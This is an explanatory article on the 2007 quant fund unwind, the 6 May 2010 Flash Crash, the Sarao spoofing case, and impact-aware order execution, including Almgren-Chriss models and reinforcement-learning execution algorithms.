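Khandani and Lo also simulated a market maker that bought the shares that had fallen most in the past five minutes and shorted those that had risen most. Positions held for an hour gained an average of 0.07% on 1 August and 0.09% on 2 August, but lost an average of 0.62% on 8 August. Trading linked to the five measures was not much heavier that day than earlier in the week, except in shares with strong or weak past returns, so they suspect that market makers had withdrawn. Many market makers were hedge funds with no obligation to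 keep trading. The withdrawal is an inference, because the simulated market maker would also have lost money if the selling had simply become more persistent.

### Two funds with the same holdings

Suppose funds A and B each have $10 million of capital. Each owns 400,000 shares of one company and has shorted 400,000 shares of another, all at $100, so its leverage is 8:1. Selling 100,000 shares lowers a stock's price by $1, and buying 100,000 raises it by $1. Fund B's rules require it to close half its positions if it loses 15% of its capital.

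Fund A has lost money on mortgages and closes half its positions to raise cash. This pushes the shares that both funds own down to $98 and the shares they have both shorted up to $102. Fund B loses $0.8 million on each side, or 16% of its capital. That breaches its limit, so it sells too.

| | Shares owned | Shares shorted | Fund B's capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 | $100 | $10.0 million |
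| Fund A closes half | $98 | $102 | $8.4 million |
| Fund B closes half | $96 | $104 | $7.2 million |
| Prices recover | $100 | $100 | $8.8 million |

Fund B ends with a loss of 12%, although both prices are back where they began. It closed half its positions at bad prices, so it gained only half as much from the recovery. If it had kept all its positions, it would have lost nothing. Fund A's remaining positions also lost value because of B's selling, and a third fund with the same holdings and the same limit would have had to sell as well.

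### Why the risk models missed the danger

A fund's risk model usually uses past prices to estimate how much the shares in its portfolio fluctuate and how closely they move together. In the example, fund B's model could describe both companies perfectly and still leave out the danger, which came from fund A's mortgage losses and the size of its holdings. If fund A had never sold in a hurry before, past prices would not show the effect of such a sale.

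Khandani and Lo illustrate this with an imaginary strategy that buys every share with an odd identification number and shorts every share with an even one. The numbers have nothing to do with the companies' businesses, so past prices would give no reason to expect the odd-numbered shares to fall together. But if the strategy became popular and one large fund abandoned it, the odd-numbered shares would fall together.

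In August 1998, Russia defaulted on its debt and the highly leveraged hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to collapse, but the simulated contrarian strategy was almost unaffected. Khandani and Lo suggest that at the time less money followed such strategies, funds borrowed less, and fewer firms traded both bonds and shares in this way. A fund that tested its model on 1998 data would have been falsely reassured, because the market had become much more crowded by 2007.

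The strategy's steady profits also made it look safe, which encouraged funds to use more leverage. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, even one such day should practically never happen, so it is far more likely that the risk estimates were wrong. Many funds also used the same few commercial risk models, which probably made their portfolios more alike.

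### Could the funds have held on?

Khandani and Lo call the decision to cut positions "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". Selling reduced each fund's exposure to further losses, but it also deepened everyone's losses on Thursday and left the sellers with smaller positions for Friday's rebound.

Whether a fund could wait depended largely on how much it had already borrowed. From Tuesday to Thursday, the strategy's daily losses added up to about 14% of its capital at leverage of 4:1, 27% at 8:1 and 34% at 10:1. Khandani and Lo report that leverage between 4:1 and 10:1 was common. In the example, fund A's selling causes losses that raise fund B's leverage from 8:1 to about 9.5:1. A lender that allowed no more than 9:1 would have made fund B sell even if fund B had no loss limit of its own.

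On Thursday evening, a manager with patient lenders still had to judge whether prices would recover, without knowing how much other funds had left to sell. If those funds had been only halfway through their selling, holding on could have ruined the manager's own fund. The funds would have done better as a group if all had waited, but each could reduce its own losses by selling before the others.

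Agreeing in advance to borrow less would have been difficult for a similar reason. As Khandani and Lo point out, any fund that broke the agreement could earn higher returns while the others' caution kept the market safer. An investor with spare capital who followed the contrarian strategy without extra leverage, took positions based on price moves on 8 or 9 August and held them for five days would have earned more than 8%, before costs.

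### Measuring crowding

Crowding is hard to measure, partly because every purchase is also a sale. A trade can have many holders without being dangerous. *Radical Complexity* (2021) observes that the most crowded trade is owning the stock market, and defines a crowded strategy as one whose followers trade in the same direction at the same time. It roughly estimates that if investors gradually withdrew $250 billion from funds that buy cheap shares and short expensive ones, those funds would lose about 20% in a year from price impact alone.

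One way to detect such a strategy is to work out what its followers would trade on a given day and compare this with the orders that reach the market. *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (2020) does this for several well-known strategies. The method doesn't require any fund's records, but it works best while the funds are trading, and a fund may hold a large position for months before it has to sell.

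Data on holdings would help with that. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) points out that funds with quite different AI models can still make the same trades, and that attributing a shared movement to crowding requires evidence on holdings as well as prices. Prime brokers, the banks that lend to hedge funds and process their trades, can see their own clients' positions.

Goldman Sachs publishes summaries of such data. HedgeCo's *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) reports that on three days in 2026, stock-picking, quantitative and multi-strategy hedge funds all lost more than 0.8%. The most recent was 15 October, as funds sold shares in companies linked to AI. There had been no such day between the Covid pandemic and the end of 2025, which suggests that the funds' holdings had become more alike. Crowding was probably not the only cause, since Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger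 widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026) also attributes that month's losses to geopolitical shocks and volatile credit markets.

Attempts to predict crashes from crowding have had mixed results. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) re-examines earlier figures on how often strategies crashed when a crowding signal was high or low. For strategies that bet on short-term reversals, as the contrarian one does, the crash rate was 16.9% when the signal was high and 9.2% when it was low, a difference that could be due to chance. For strategies that buy recent winners, the rate was lower when the signal was high (10.9%) than when it was low (28.2%). The paper warns that the figures remain unverified. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) measured crowding by the number of similar strategies launched in the same year, and found no direct effect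 on how much their returns later declined.

*From Risk Scoring to Risk Allocation* (2026) reports what look like much better predictions. It scored 523 trading days for crash risk, on the theory that crashes tend to follow common market conditions rather than unusual ones. In about 94% of comparisons, a day shortly before a crash scored higher than an ordinary day. But crashes were so rare that only about 9% of warnings of a crash within five days were correct, averaged over different alarm thresholds. For warnings of a crash within 20 days, 49% were correct. In the test period, only four days counted as being within five days before a crash, and 24 as being within 20 days. Because the periods following neighbouring days overlap, these days may represent only one or two separate crashes.

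## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average had never before fallen by so many points within a day. During the fall, an execution algorithm was selling a very large quantity of stock index futures. It sold at a rate tied to the market's trading volume, regardless of price, and its own sales added to that volume.

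The evidence about who traded is much better than for August 2007. Kirilenko and colleagues, all of whom had worked for the CFTC, had a record of every trade in the futures contract, with an account number for each buyer and seller. The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), which CFTC and SEC staff wrote jointly. They based part of it on an early version of the Kirilenko study, so it is not an independent check on that study. The trading records are confidential, and Kirilenko and colleagues doubt that other researchers will ever verify their results.

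### Thirty-six minutes

The futures contract was the E-mini S&P 500, which trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. So many kinds of traders use the E-mini that changes in the value of the US stock market tend to show up in its price first.

Investors were nervous and liquidity was thinning before the crash. Schapiro (2010), the SEC chair, told the Senate that the Dow was down about 1.5% by 2 p.m. Eastern time, amid worries about Greece's finances and an uncertain British election.

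At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which the press later named as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The company had previously made a comparable sale much more slowly.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a minute, bought some of the first contracts, as did longer-term investors. Arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold the underlying shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. This passed some of the selling pressure on to the stock market.

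By 2.45 p.m. the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini had fallen by 5.1% in 13 minutes. The order book now held bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At its average pace until then, the algorithm would have sold more than twice as many contracts in the next minute as the remaining bids covered.

At 2.45.28 p.m., CME's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3.08 p.m. the E-mini had risen by 6.4%, back to roughly where it had started. In the meantime, many individual shares had fallen much further than the futures.

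The company lost heavily by selling so fast. If it sold the 35,000 contracts at an even rate while the price fell steadily, it received on average about 2.5% less for them than the price at 2.32 p.m., a shortfall of nearly $50 million, although its order did not cause the whole fall.

### A pace set by trading volume

Traders often tie the speed of a large sale to volume, because heavy trading usually means many people are ready to buy. Over the previous three days, an average of about 5,900 E-minis had traded each minute. At nine per cent of that volume, or about 530 contracts a minute, the whole sale would have taken well over two hours. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, and the algorithm sold almost half the order in 13 minutes.

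Some of the extra volume came from the algorithm's own sales. Suppose that intermediaries pass each contract among themselves, reselling it h times within the same minute. One sale by the algorithm then adds 1 + h contracts to the volume, and a minute later the algorithm sells 9% of them. Each contract it sells therefore causes it to sell a further

0.09 × (1 + h)

contracts in the next minute. This is a feedback gain, like that of portfolio insurance, except that here the sales respond to volume instead of price.

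As an illustration, let other trading amount to 10,000 contracts a minute whatever the algorithm does, and let h be 5. In the first minute the algorithm sells 900 contracts. With the resales, these add 5,400 to the volume, so in the second minute it sells 9% of 15,400, or 1,386. In the third it sells 1,648. If S is the algorithm's sales per minute and V is the other trading, the pace settles when

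S = 0.09 × (V + (1 + h)S), which gives S = 0.09V / (1 − 0.09(1 + h)).

| Resales per contract (h) | Gain | Algorithm's sales per minute | Total volume per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 989 | 10,989 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 1,233 | 13,699 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 1,957 | 21,739 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 4,737 | 52,632 |

With eight resales, the algorithm sells almost five times as fast as with none, although no additional buyer has arrived. Volume no longer indicates liquidity, because it is rising only from intermediaries reselling the same contracts to each other more often. Once the number of resales, h, is slightly above 10, the gain reaches one and the algorithm sells faster and faster until the order is complete.

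Nobody knows the real value of h, which probably changed from minute to minute. Total volume over the 36 minutes was about 14 times the size of the order, but much of it came from trades unrelated to the algorithm. The calculation also leaves out the price. As prices fell, other traders also sold, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster.

### The hot potato

Kirilenko and colleagues looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout the day while holding few contracts at any time. They classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the other 179 as market makers. In the 2017 version of their study, they report that the two groups' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts over the four days studied. That was less than a tenth of the mutual fund company's order, so these traders could hold only a small part of it until longer-term buyers arrived.

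In the first ten minutes of the crash, high-frequency traders added about 3,000 contracts to their holdings. Some then began to sell quickly, and in the last minute before the pause, many of the buyers were other high-frequency traders who were also trying to reduce their holdings. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 p.m., high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of total volume, but their combined holdings changed by only about 200. Kirilenko and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect.

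By those figures, roughly 55,000 contracts changed hands in the 14 seconds. At that rate, a full minute's volume would have been about 236,000, and the 9% rule would have required the algorithm to sell about 21,000 contracts in the next minute, eight times its average pace during the fall. The pause began one second after those 14 seconds ended.

In a June 2010 survey, more than 80% of US retail financial advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main contributor to the volatility on 6 May. The 2014 version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues concludes that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash" but made it worse by demanding immediacy, meaning that they traded at once against other people's standing orders instead of posting their own and waiting.

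The study gives an example of how this can be profitable. Suppose bids for only 100 contracts are left at 1,000.00 and sellers keep arriving. The fastest traders sell 100 contracts to those bidders and immediately bid for 100 more at 999.75, the next price down. If the selling continues, they buy back at the lower price and make $1,250 between them. If it stops, they can usually buy back at the price they sold at. When the price falls, the slower market makers who bought from them are left with contracts that have just lost value. Market makers who expect this will hold fewer contracts and withdraw sooner when prices become volatile.

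High-frequency traders evidently sold ahead of price falls. On the three days before the crash, they accounted for 34% of all sales to standing bidders, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before the best bid fell. On 6 May both shares were lower, at 26% and 39%, and other fast traders, possibly arbitrageurs, made up most of the difference.

The 2017 version places more weight on a different result, finding no significant change in how high-frequency traders' holdings moved with the price while prices were falling. This is only limited reassurance, because the test uses the group's combined holdings, which hot-potato trading barely alters. Unchanged behaviour can also do far more damage in a thin order book. If price impact is inversely proportional to depth, as Cont and colleagues found in ordinary trading, the same sale moves the price about a hundred times as far when only 1% of the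 depth is left.

### Stop-loss orders and stub quotes

The E-mini began to recover after the pause, but trading in many individual shares was still breaking down. Sudden price moves had led market makers to pause their programs, withdraw their orders or offer much worse prices. Falling prices then triggered stop-loss orders from individual investors. These typically became market orders, which sold at the best bid available, however low.

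For some shares, the best bid left was a stub quote, a price at which nobody was supposed to trade. Market makers had to keep both a bid and an ask in the market at all times, and one that did not want to trade could comply by bidding one cent and asking, say, $100,000. Once the genuine bids had gone, a stop-loss order set at $35 on a $40 share could sell it for a cent.

In one such case, described in minutes published by the SEC and CFTC (2010), bids for an unnamed share fell almost to zero within five seconds. The market stayed at the stub quote for ten seconds or more while trades went through. Gregg Berman of the SEC pointed out that some counterparties, or at least computer systems, would trade the share at a penny. The bids then recovered as fast as they had fallen.

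Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* reports that Procter & Gamble fell from around $60 to $39 and Apple dropped by about 20% from roughly $250. Some Apple shares also traded at nearly $100,000, presumably because a market order to buy had reached a sell-side stub quote.

Between 2.40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2.40 levels. Many came from individual investors. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but sales of Procter & Gamble at $39 stood because the loss, about 35%, was below the 60% threshold.

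Cancelling trades also creates a risk for traders that buy during a crash. Suppose a trader buys a $40 share for $10 and resells it for $20. The purchase is 75% below the earlier price and the sale is 50% below it, so if the threshold for cancelling trades is 60%, only the purchase is cancelled. The trader has then sold a share it does not own and may have to buy a replacement for $40. A trader that doesn't know where the threshold will be has a reason to stay out of the market when its bids would help most.

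### Was the mutual fund's order to blame?

In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded from the staff report that "there was no one culprit". He stressed the bad news from Europe and the shortage of buyers as well as the 75,000-contract sale. The report gave the sale a central role, but Euromoney's *Circular trading* reports that several market participants did not believe the sale had caused the crash.

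CME objected that the order was a small share of trading. It amounted to about 1.5% of the day's E-mini volume during stock market hours. But the algorithm's rule kept its share of volume near 9% however fast it sold, as in every row of the table above. An order's low share of volume is therefore a poor measure of its effect, particularly when high-frequency traders are selling the same contracts back and forth.

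A better comparison is with traders who changed their holdings substantially. Kirilenko and colleagues classify an account as a fundamental seller or buyer if its holdings changed over the day by at least 15% of the contracts it traded. The remaining larger accounts, which they call opportunistic traders, include arbitrageurs. The table shows each group's net purchases, with net sales as negative numbers.

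| | During the fall | During the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental sellers | −83,599 | −110,177 |
| Fundamental buyers | +49,665 | +110,369 |
| Opportunistic traders | +31,446 | +3,909 |

During the fall, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. The algorithm sold about 35,000 in that time, enough to account for the whole gap, so it is hard to dismiss the order as too small to matter. The market might still have been turbulent without it, because the other sellers and buyers might have behaved differently. In the minutes around the low, fundamental sellers together sold between 10,000 and 20,000 contracts a minute, several times the algorithm's average pace, and some of them were probably reacting to the fall.

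The recovery also shows that heavy selling alone was not enough to bring prices down. The algorithm still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when the pause began, and it went on selling as prices rose. By then fundamental buyers matched the sellers almost exactly.

Critics have also questioned how aggressively the algorithm traded. Nanex, a market data company, argued that it never sent orders that would trade immediately against standing bids. If so, its orders waited for buyers, and other traders must have used up the bids. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, a study by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of the algorithm's sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders. Some of its orders therefore did wait for buyers, but its market orders used up bids.

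### Did arbitrage break down?

Menkveld and Yueshen explain the crash through the links between markets. Arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY normally lets a large seller of futures, in effect, sell to SPY buyers too. Menkveld (2017) argues that when such arbitrage weakens, a large seller can sell only to buyers in its own market, who may be few. Index arbitrage had stopped in a similar way on the afternoon of 19 October 1987.

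Arbitrageurs also passed the selling on from futures to shares, which could spread the fall. When arbitrage failed, its failure could deepen the fall locally. Menkveld and Yueshen measured the strength of arbitrage by how far prices for the same asset differed between markets. They report in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that these differences widened just before the crash. The shares whose prices first diverged between markets were also the first to crash.

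The order of events supports their explanation, but sudden volatility could have produced both the price differences and the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call the evidence "suggestive" in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. Opportunistic traders were also still net buyers of futures during the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues think many of them were selling shares at the same time, which would mean that arbitrage continued for at least part of the fall. Records of futures trades alone cannot show when arbitrage stopped.

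### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

Nearly five years after the crash, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, of contributing to it. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) alleged that Sarao had used an automated system for spoofing since 2009. Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. Many fake sell orders can make other traders expect the price to fall, so they lower or withdraw their bids.

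Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015) reports that Sarao's offers on 6 May totalled about $200 million. The program replaced or modified them about 19,000 times before cancelling them. According to a passage quoted by the brokerage Themis Trading, they made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in CME's E-mini book from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. Eastern time. The official investigators missed this in 2010. James Moser, who oversaw the CFTC's work on the official report as the agency's acting chief economist, said the investigators had the entire order book but did not look for spoofing.

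Sarao later admitted the allegations, including that he had successfully manipulated the market on at least 12 days, among them 6 May 2010, and had attempted to do so tens of thousands of times (CFTC, 2016). He also admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book on 6 May, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

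It is much harder to show that Sarao caused the crash. Sarao's offers left the book at 2.40, eight minutes after the mutual fund company started selling and five minutes before the low, so they were absent during the worst of the fall. Sarao also successfully manipulated prices on at least 11 other days, none of which became known for a comparable crash, so the spoofing was not enough to produce one by itself. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* quotes the CFTC's expert witness, Terrence Hendershott, as finding only that the program "contributed to the overall Order Book imbalances" before the crash. FindKnowDo's commentary in *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* calls the CFTC's stronger claim, that Sarao caused the crash, "unsupported". The fake offers most likely discouraged some buyers and left the market slightly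 weaker when the large sale began.

### Was there a warning?

Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do, and may withdraw if they suspect they are doing so. This danger is called order-flow toxicity. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara proposed estimating it from the imbalance between buying and selling. Their method divides trading into blocks of equal volume, so the measure updates faster when trading is heavy. Kirilenko and colleagues note that these researchers found abnormal readings in the hours before the Flash Crash, which suggested that regulators or traders could have anticipated the crash.

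Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this, finding that the measure peaked after the crash and that most of its apparent power to predict volatility came from its link with trading volume. Even a clear rise before the crash would be weak evidence that the measure is useful as an alarm, since that depends on how often it rises on days when nothing follows. Simpler signs of danger, such as the thinning of bids, were also present on 6 May, but the algorithm's rule did not take them into account.

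### The five-second pause

CME's pause came from a safeguard called Stop Logic, which is meant to interrupt cascades of stop-loss orders. It pauses trading before the orders go through if they would move the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points in either direction, or a little over half a per cent. During the five-second pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction then sets a new starting price, as at the beginning of the day.

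During the pause, high-frequency traders could not pass contracts to each other, the algorithm could not use up more bids, and slower traders had a few seconds to place orders at the new price. Fundamental buyers' net purchases rose by about a third, from about 3,700 contracts a minute during the fall to about 4,900 during the recovery. Fundamental sellers' net sales fell by about a fifth, from about 6,200 a minute to 4,900. These figures are averages over the whole fall and the whole recovery.

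The timing suggests that the pause helped, but prices had already fallen far enough to attract bargain hunters and might have recovered without it. A safeguard triggered only by an extreme fall will often operate near a low, so a recovery soon afterwards is weak evidence that it worked. Judging its effect would require comparing other falls of similar size and speed, some with a pause and some without. Even if the pause worked on 6 May, that would not show how long pauses should be, or whether they help when real bad news justifies lower prices.

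In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of short pauses with an organised reopening, so that traders pool their orders instead of racing to trade first. They acknowledge that this is harder for individual shares, which trade on several competing exchanges. On 6 May, many shares kept falling after futures trading resumed, and some reached their stub quotes. US exchanges later adopted a system of coordinated price limits and pauses for individual shares, called Limit Up-Limit Down.

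## Executing a large order with its own price impact in view

The mutual fund company that sold 75,000 E-mini contracts during the Flash Crash had sold at least as many in a single day within the previous year. For that earlier sale, according to MarketWatch's summary of the official findings, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the company combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, an average of at most 250 a minute. On 6 May 2010, an algorithm that took account only of volume sold 75,000 in about 20 minutes, or 3,750 a minute.

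The earlier sale caused no comparable crash, which suggests that the method mattered, but market conditions may also explain the difference. On 6 May, the value of standing bids for the E-mini had already shrunk by 55% before the sale began. The earlier sale was also slower, involved human judgement and took price into account, so the comparison cannot show how much each of these contributed. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, called the May sale "a case of sloppy order execution" (Los Angeles Times, 2010).

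The alternative is impact-aware execution, which sets the speed of an order by balancing its expected price impact against the risk of waiting.

### The best time to take over a sale

*Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) sets out the standard version of the problem. A trader has to sell a fixed number of shares by a deadline. Selling quickly pushes the price down, but selling slowly leaves the trader holding shares whose price may fall for other reasons.

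The model separates two kinds of price impact. Temporary impact is the discount needed to attract enough buyers quickly, and it disappears once the selling stops. Permanent impact is a lasting change in the price, which can occur, for instance, when other traders take the selling as a sign that the shares are worth less.

Suppose the trader sells at a constant rate of X/T shares a day.

- Each share sold permanently lowers the price by γ, so the price ends γX lower. The average share sells after half of that fall, at a total cost of ½γX², however long the sale takes.
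- Temporary impact lowers the price of every share by η times the selling rate, or ηX/T. Over X shares, that costs ηX²/T.
- Half the spread, plus fees, costs a fixed amount ε per share.

The expected cost is therefore

½γX² + εX + ηX²/T

The risk depends on σ, the typical daily price movement in dollars. The variance of the cost is σ²X²T/3, where the 3 comes from averaging the square of a holding that shrinks evenly to zero. The trader minimises the expected cost plus a times the variance, where a measures how much the trader dislikes risk. Only two terms depend on T:

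ηX²/T + aσ²X²T/3

The first falls as T grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives ηX²/T² = aσ²X²/3, so the best horizon is

T = √(3η / (aσ²))

Almgren and Chriss give the example of selling a million shares, priced at $50 each, in a company with a daily trading volume of 5 million shares. With σ = 0.95, η = 0.0000025, γ = 0.00000025, ε = 0.0625 and a = 0.000001, the best horizon is about 2.9 days. The table compares this horizon with other choices for continuous selling.

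| Days taken | Expected cost | Standard deviation of cost | Expected cost plus risk penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.69 million | $0.55 million | $2.99 million |
| 2.9 | $1.05 million | $0.93 million | $1.92 million |
| 5 | $0.69 million | $1.23 million | $2.19 million |
| 10 | $0.44 million | $1.73 million | $3.45 million |

A trader who dislikes risk can do better than a constant rate by selling more at the start, when the most shares are exposed to price moves. With the same parameters and no deadline, the best schedule sells about 45% of the remaining shares each day. Its expected cost is about $0.94 million, with a standard deviation of $0.87 million, both lower than for the 2.9-day sale.

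The order's size does not appear in the formula for T. Almgren and Chriss acknowledge that this seems wrong, since a larger order should take longer. The result follows from their assumption that impact is linear, which makes both the temporary cost and the variance grow with the square of the order's size. They suggest using a higher η for larger orders.

The formula can also mislead a seller in a crisis. If volatility doubles and η stays at its usual value, the best horizon halves, so the algorithm sells twice as fast in a market that is already unstable. But η should rise when bids disappear. With 1% of the usual depth left, as on 6 May, the earlier estimate implies an η about 100 times higher, which makes the best horizon ten times longer if volatility is unchanged.

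Almgren and Chriss warn that unanticipated events can upset any optimal schedule. They recommend watching the market and reacting quickly. As a rough alternative, they suggest setting the volatility parameter artificially high from the start. The higher setting makes the algorithm sell faster but doesn't prepare it for a loss of liquidity.

### The square-root law

For large orders, the square-root law mentioned earlier puts the average price change at

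I ≈ Y × σ × √(Q/V)

where Q is the size of the order, V is the day's trading volume and σ is now the daily volatility as a percentage. Y is a constant, usually not far from one. For the order above, Q/V is 0.2 and σ is 1.9%. With Y equal to one, the expected fall is 1.9% × √0.2, about 0.85%, or 42 cents a share. An order twice as large would lower the price by about 1.2%, and the first tenth of an order causes almost a third of its total impact.

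If the price falls along this curve during the sale, the average share sells for about 28 cents less than the starting price, so the sale costs roughly $280,000, far less than the $2.69 million in the table for a one-day sale. Almgren and Chriss based their parameters on rules of thumb, so the table is more useful as an illustration of the trade-off than as a prediction of actual costs. If η were a tenth of their figure, the best horizon would be 0.9 days.

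*Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) is the most thorough test of the law, using records that track individual trading accounts in all liquid shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. It treated a run of purchases or sales by the same trader as one large order and estimated the power of Q separately for each share. The 2,299 estimates averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. The same method gave the same average and almost as much variation in artificial data that followed an exact square-root law, so most of the differences between shares were probably measurement error. The average across 1,293 active traders was 0.493. The results contradict two well-known theories that predict different powers for different shares.

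*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) found that a square root fitted price impact in Apple shares much better than a straight line. This is weaker evidence because the data were anonymous, so Vasaikar had to guess which trades belonged to the same order. Correcting for bias lowered the estimate of Y, the law's scaling constant, from 0.69 to 0.34, so a cost forecast could be wrong by a factor of two even if the shape of the law is right.

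*Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) examines 7.7 million orders from US institutions and finds that the law works reasonably well for orders of between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. It also notes that how long an order takes does not directly matter, which seems to contradict Almgren and Chriss. But the study leaves out orders that made up 30% or more of trading while being filled. The law therefore describes orders that traders had already spread out, and cannot show what would happen if they sold everything at once.

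*The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) reports that there is no agreement on why the square-root law of price impact holds. In the simulations in *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026), the law holds only when traders split their orders and others replace the liquidity those orders use up. The second condition failed during the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

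### What different schedules do when liquidity disappears

Traders commonly spread an order by volume, time or price. The table shows roughly what each approach would have meant for the 75,000 contracts, assuming that prices still fell as they did. Prices would probably have fallen less with smaller sales.

| Schedule | Rule | Contracts sold in the 13-minute fall |
|---|---|---|
| Volume-following | Sell 9% of the previous minute's volume | About 35,000 (actual) |
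| Time-slicing | Sell 250 a minute for five hours | 3,250 |
| Price-sensitive | Sell 250 a minute, but pause if the price is more than 1% below its starting level | Fewer than 3,250 |

Volume-following has a sound basis in normal markets. *Robust Strategies for Optimal Order Execution in the Almgren-Chriss Framework* (2012) shows that selling at a constant rate has the lowest expected cost. If traders measure time by market volume instead of by the clock, a constant rate means selling a fixed share of trading volume. If volume falls when bids disappear, a volume-following algorithm correctly slows down. On 6 May, intermediaries reselling to one another raised volume as bids disappeared, so the algorithm sped up.

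Time-slicing avoids that feedback because neither volume nor price affects its pace, but this also means it doesn't slow down when few bids remain. Just before the pause, even 250 more sales would have used up about a quarter of the remaining bids.

A price-sensitive schedule would have stopped selling during the fall and could have resumed within about half an hour, once prices had recovered. But if the fall had reflected lasting bad news, the company would have kept most of its exposure while prices stayed low. Such a schedule also has to sell less as the price falls, the opposite of a stop-loss order.

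A seller can combine the approaches, for example by selling in proportion to market volume, up to a maximum number of contracts a minute, and setting a minimum price. The price limit may conflict with a deadline, so the seller has to decide in advance which takes priority.

### How much does careful execution save?

The evidence that large orders move prices is much stronger than the evidence on how much impact-aware execution saves. *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact* (Almgren, Thum and colleagues, 2005) is the most relevant study of execution speed. It analysed 29,509 orders that Citigroup executed in large US companies between December 2001 and June 2003, and found that temporary impact rose with the selling rate to the power of 3/5. On that estimate, a trader who takes twice as long to sell the same order pays about a third less for temporary impact.

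That figure is uncertain because nobody assigned the speeds at random. Traders may have hurried when they expected the price to move against them, in which case part of the apparent cost of speed comes from a price move that would have happened anyway.

Savings are also hard to detect. The average order cost 0.04% of its value, but individual results ranged from a gain of 3.74% to a loss of 3.55%, mostly because of unrelated price movements. To confirm a saving of 0.01%, a firm would probably have to compare thousands of orders, ideally assigned to execution algorithms at random.

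### Algorithms that learn to execute

An algorithm can learn a schedule by reinforcement learning instead of following a formula. It tries different actions and favours those that earn higher rewards. The reward might be the sale proceeds minus a penalty for unsold shares. Training takes thousands of attempts, so it normally happens in a simulator, and what the algorithm learns depends on how the simulated market reacts.

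*Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) reports that many earlier studies trained trading agents in environments that ignored the agents' price impact. *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that in a replay of recorded orders, an algorithm's trades affect prices only temporarily. Balch and colleagues add that the algorithm may learn to exploit price patterns that its own trading would have eliminated.

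Espana, Hafsi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models*, trained an algorithm to buy shares in a simulated market that reacts to its orders. Orders arrive and traders cancel them at rates that depend on how many orders are already waiting at each price. When a purchase uses up the best ask, the midpoint between the best bid and ask rises by about 0.8 ticks on average (a tick is the smallest possible price step), then falls by about 0.1 at the next event. The algorithm could use the time, the shares still to buy, the price and the depth of the book, and it outperformed standard schedules.

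*Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) describes learned strategies that also beat standard schedules in simulated markets. The other traders in these markets included some who responded to imbalances in the order book and one with a large order of its own.

These results show that algorithms can learn to use information that a fixed schedule ignores. The results provide little evidence about crises, because the order book in the Espana study always tends to return to its usual state, and the simulator usually refills it quickly after a price change. An algorithm trained there gets almost no practice in a market that other traders have abandoned.

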